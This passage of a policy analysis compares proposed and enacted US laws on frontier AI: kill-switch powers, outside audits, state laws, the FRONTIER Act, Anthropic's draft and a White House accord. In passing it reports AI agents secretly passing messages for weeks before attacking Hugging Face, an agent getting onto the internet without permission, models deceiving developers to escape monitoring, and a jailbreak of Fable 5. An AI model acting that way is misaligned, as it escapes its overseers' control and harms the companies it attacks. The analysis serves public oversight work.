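If judges applied that standard to AI models, Gottheimer's time limit would help his bill, but the binding recommendations would be vulnerable unless the government had to defend them in court. Anthropic's draft would fit the standard best. Judges might not apply the standard at all to a company like OpenAI, which sells access to a model on its own servers and publishes no code. A developer of open-weight models would have a better claim because it publishes the parameters themselves, so the First Amendment could give the strongest protection to releases that can't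 be reversed.

#### Shutting a model down afterwards

Review before release will miss some problems, as the jailbreak of Fable 5 showed. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that addresses the period after release. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or stop them (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

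A shutdown power burdens law-abiding developers little until officials use it, whereas review delays every covered release. A shutdown can also address dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model. But it cannot recall an open-weight model, and it comes too late if an attacker already has a working exploit. Congress has good reason to want both powers for closed models, but review is more important for open-weight ones.

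### The 2026 election and the next Congress

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. Democrats can now decide which bills get hearings and votes. Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that gave their draft its best chance, although their support could still persuade other Republicans.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need at least four Republicans. Hawley already supports mandatory evaluation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, about 31 House Republicans.

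Trump could well veto such a bill. In September he called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. He later signed an accord with AI companies based on voluntary measures. But his administration has asked developers for their models before release and has shut one down. Trump might accept a law that gave his officials a clearer version of the powers they already want, if nobody presented it as a way to slow AI development.

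Public opinion favours some kind of action. The Associated Press reported that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI had been developing "too fast". Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The exit poll result is harder to interpret because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. People oppose these centres because of concerns about electricity and water as well as rogue agents. Neither poll covered whether the NSA should review models, so a legislator who opposed Gottheimer's bill could still claim to share the public's concern.

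Advocacy groups are trying to turn this unease into support for stronger measures. Around the start of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The same week, Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency.

Democrats first have to settle who will write the laws. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader on December 1 by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains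 that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had to split a 269-page AI draft into 11 bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

In its last weeks, the old Congress did more about chips and electricity than about testing. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protections for electricity customers from the cost of data centres. After a scandal at Nvidia, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lau and colleagues report that one of the proposals would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. If that proposal became law, the argument that a 60-day review would give China the lead would be somewhat weaker.

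The main steps on frontier models were the introduction of Gottheimer's bill and the launch of a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to investigate incidents quickly. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him.

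Gottheimer's, Hawley's and Sanders's bills will all lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the legislative framework the White House published in March, which asked Congress to protect children and keep electricity prices down, among other things. A modest review requirement would be more likely to become law as part of such a package than alone, because a veto would also block things Trump had asked for.

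## Outside audits, state laws and the White House accord

Government review before release would need many official testers. Other proposals rely mainly on third-party audits, in which an outside, non-government body examines a developer or its models. These proposals would also legally require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In September 2026, six companies promised outside audits in a voluntary accord with President Trump.

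### What an auditor can see

An audit can reveal problems in how a company works that testing one of its models would not. An official who tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June would have learned how well it could hack, but not that OpenAI let many tests share one set of credentials, or that its responders had advised against stopping a run after a real alert. An auditor could have learned both by reading the incident log and interviewing the responders.

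The auditor would also have needed to come at the right time. OpenAI's agents left each other messages for 59 days before they attacked Hugging Face. One visit a year on a random date would have had about a 16% chance of falling within those 59 days, and two visits six months apart would have had about a 32% chance. An auditor with continuous access to the company's alerts would have had a better chance.

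Developers usually pay for their own audits, and an auditor has a reason not to upset a company that can replace it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. Enron collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts for years, and Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

There is experimental evidence that changing how auditors are hired and supervised can improve audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For some factories, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The economists wrote in 2013 that these auditors reported pollution more truthfully and that the factories they audited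 polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

Someone also has to decide who is competent to audit an AI company. If any firm can call itself an AI auditor, developers can shop for a lenient one. But government officials who license auditors can favour some firms and threaten others.

Private auditors without security clearances are least able to assess classified threats. They can check whether a company tested a model for nuclear dangers, but they may be unable to judge whether the test included the right questions.

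### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must follow the framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

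SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident it noticed in May 2026, when an agent got onto the internet without permission. The law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the model's behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

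New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties resemble California's, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits from 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in these three laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowed people to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give companies a reason to seek certification, but also to choose the least demanding certifier.

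### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. They would also undergo outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

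In exchange, the draft would freeze state laws on the development of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use the models. The audit requirements would expire with the freeze unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft within hours. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a House Democratic commission on AI also found the draft inadequate. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* says many observers expected the draft to fail, partly because some in the industry opposed it too.

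Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. They introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, with two more sponsors from each party. It sets heavier duties for bigger companies. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion.

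Every large developer would hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and interview staff, and neither side could hold a financial stake in the other. The developer would pay, but the fee could not depend on the result. Because the audit would only check compliance, it would not catch a framework that was too weak, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

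Very large developers would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, monitor it continuously and report at least every six months. Its work would also cover models the company used only internally, such as the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

The test for "good enough" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expected a model to bring $20 billion a year in benefits and feared a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster were 1% a year, the expected annual loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass; at 3%, the loss would be $30 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can currently estimate the chance accurately enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

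A developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond to a critical report, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The bill does not require the developer to make the recommended changes, though Commerce's rules could. If a model turned out to be unsafe, the verifier could lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice, which gives verifiers a strong reason to be frank. But the bill also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so people harmed by careless verification would rarely get compensation from them.

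The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, it counts loss of control as such an incident even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access of late May about six weeks before the attack. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a company could argue that an agent it could still switch off had never escaped its control.

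The FRONTIER Act also uses a compute threshold, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in Biden's order. Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, Commerce could not extend the law to cover those models.

It would also take time to put the verifiers in place. If the bill became law in March 2027, Commerce would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If the department issued the first licence three months later, the largest developers could wait until about November 2028 to hire a verifier.

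Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill and promised to help refine it. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill focused on a handful of companies and spared start-ups.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Audits alone cannot stop a dangerous model, so the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend one that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The secretary could also restrict a model's development or internal use.

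According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The fine for disobeying an order could reach $10 million a day.

During the provisional period, the developer could ask for a hearing at the Commerce Department but could sue only on constitutional grounds. A shutdown as long as Claude Fable 5's could therefore begin and end before any judge considered whether the evidence supported it.

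A clause in the bill seems designed to prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received in June. It would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary who gave that reason, and avoided the word "catastrophic", might still be able to use export controls.

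This bill would also have weakened Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5. It exempts dangers from information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model, so Anthropic could not have used the exemption by showing that GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 gave the same answers. The rule avoids a weakness in Anthropic's jailbreak scale, under which developers of equally dangerous models could each cite the others' models in their own defence.

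### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 and later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It would cover only developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

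Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill under which developers would test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

To block a model, the department would have to convince a federal judge of a near-term danger on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

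This list is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's, which includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Baker Botts' description is complete, a judge could not block a model for helping someone release nerve gas in a subway. The blocking power also leaves out the danger of AI systems speeding up the development of AI, which was listed in Anthropic's June framework.

Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused damage or deaths on the required scale. The legal test concerns future risk, so the department could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face might do something far worse, but it would have to convince a judge before any such harm occurred.

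Besides protecting Anthropic from another shutdown like that of Fable 5, the draft could help it against some rivals. The company already publishes safety plans and uses outside testers, so requiring both would burden it less than a rival that does neither. The draft may not protect Anthropic from new competitors, because companies below the revenue and spending thresholds would be exempt.

Anthropic has also resisted at least one version of federal regulation. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with the company had put the three senators' bill on hold. They disagreed over whether the law should only require disclosure or also give the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

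| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposals | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Heaviest duties for those spending $10 billion on AI over three years | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | Six companies that signed |
| Outside review | Twice a year | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Regular review by registered evaluators | An external auditor or evaluator, with no set schedule |
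| Effect on state laws | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Permanent ban on rules about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides some laws on the same subjects | None |

### The fight over state laws

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress had rejected it twice before the Great American AI Act appeared. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

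Supporters of preemption want one set of national rules because a developer trains one model for the whole country, and an accident in one state can hurt people in another. So far, though, the state laws are similar enough that a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Compliance would become much more burdensome if states required different audits of the same model.

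Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the three-year freeze a "generational mistake" that would turn minimum standards into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little in return for the states' powers. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought federal legislation had become urgent after the Fable 5 shutdown.

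Anthropic takes a position between the two sides. It opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and wants any preemption to be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it would do so permanently. The draft would have overridden California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which would override only state rules about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the override is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

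It is unclear whether the bill's ban covers existing state laws. The bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", and a court might decide that duties already in force are not new. If the ban does cover existing laws, it would apply as soon as the bill passed, while developers would have up to a year to adopt a federal framework and hire an auditor. For much of that year, neither California nor the federal government could make a company follow its safety plan.

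State attorneys general could receive reports and sue developers under the federal rules, but they could not sue over violations already covered by a pending case from the US attorney general. If the US attorney general sued after a state did, the state's case would be put on hold. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore file a weak lawsuit and block state action on the same violations until that lawsuit ended.

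State laws also help federal ones pass. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that recent state laws had put pressure on Congress to act. Companies that dislike following several sets of rules have a reason to accept a national one, but they would lose that reason if Congress blocked state laws first and left federal requirements until later.

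### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on promises instead of legal duties. Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies. Unlike the developers with CAISI testing agreements, the signatories include Meta but not Microsoft.

Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, and to keep them from hacking "in unintended ways". Each also promised a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator to check them independently, and a board committee to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes these commitments at length.

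The promise to monitor models during training goes further than a review at release, and a board committee might have learned about OpenAI's message board before July. But the four commitments do not include publishing the auditor's findings. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on standards themselves.

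Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It might still have some legal effect, because a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never had one could face a Federal Trade Commission complaint for deceiving consumers.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts rejects the idea that technology executives can police themselves. In December she cited the conduct of Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who had signed the accord, as a reason for Congress to regulate. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

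As of December 4, no company appears to have published an audit carried out under the accord. Companies may still be complying, because an audit of a large developer could easily take more than two months and the company could keep the results private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promise.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has relevant experience because he previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board that inspects company auditors. The force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure, AI companies and others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026).

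Clayton's job includes planning responses to threats that AI makes possible, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. When Trump announced the force, he did not assign it to check whether companies keep the accord's promises.

On November 5 the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that the task force would protect American AI technology from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters. These dangers come mainly from people who steal or misuse AI.
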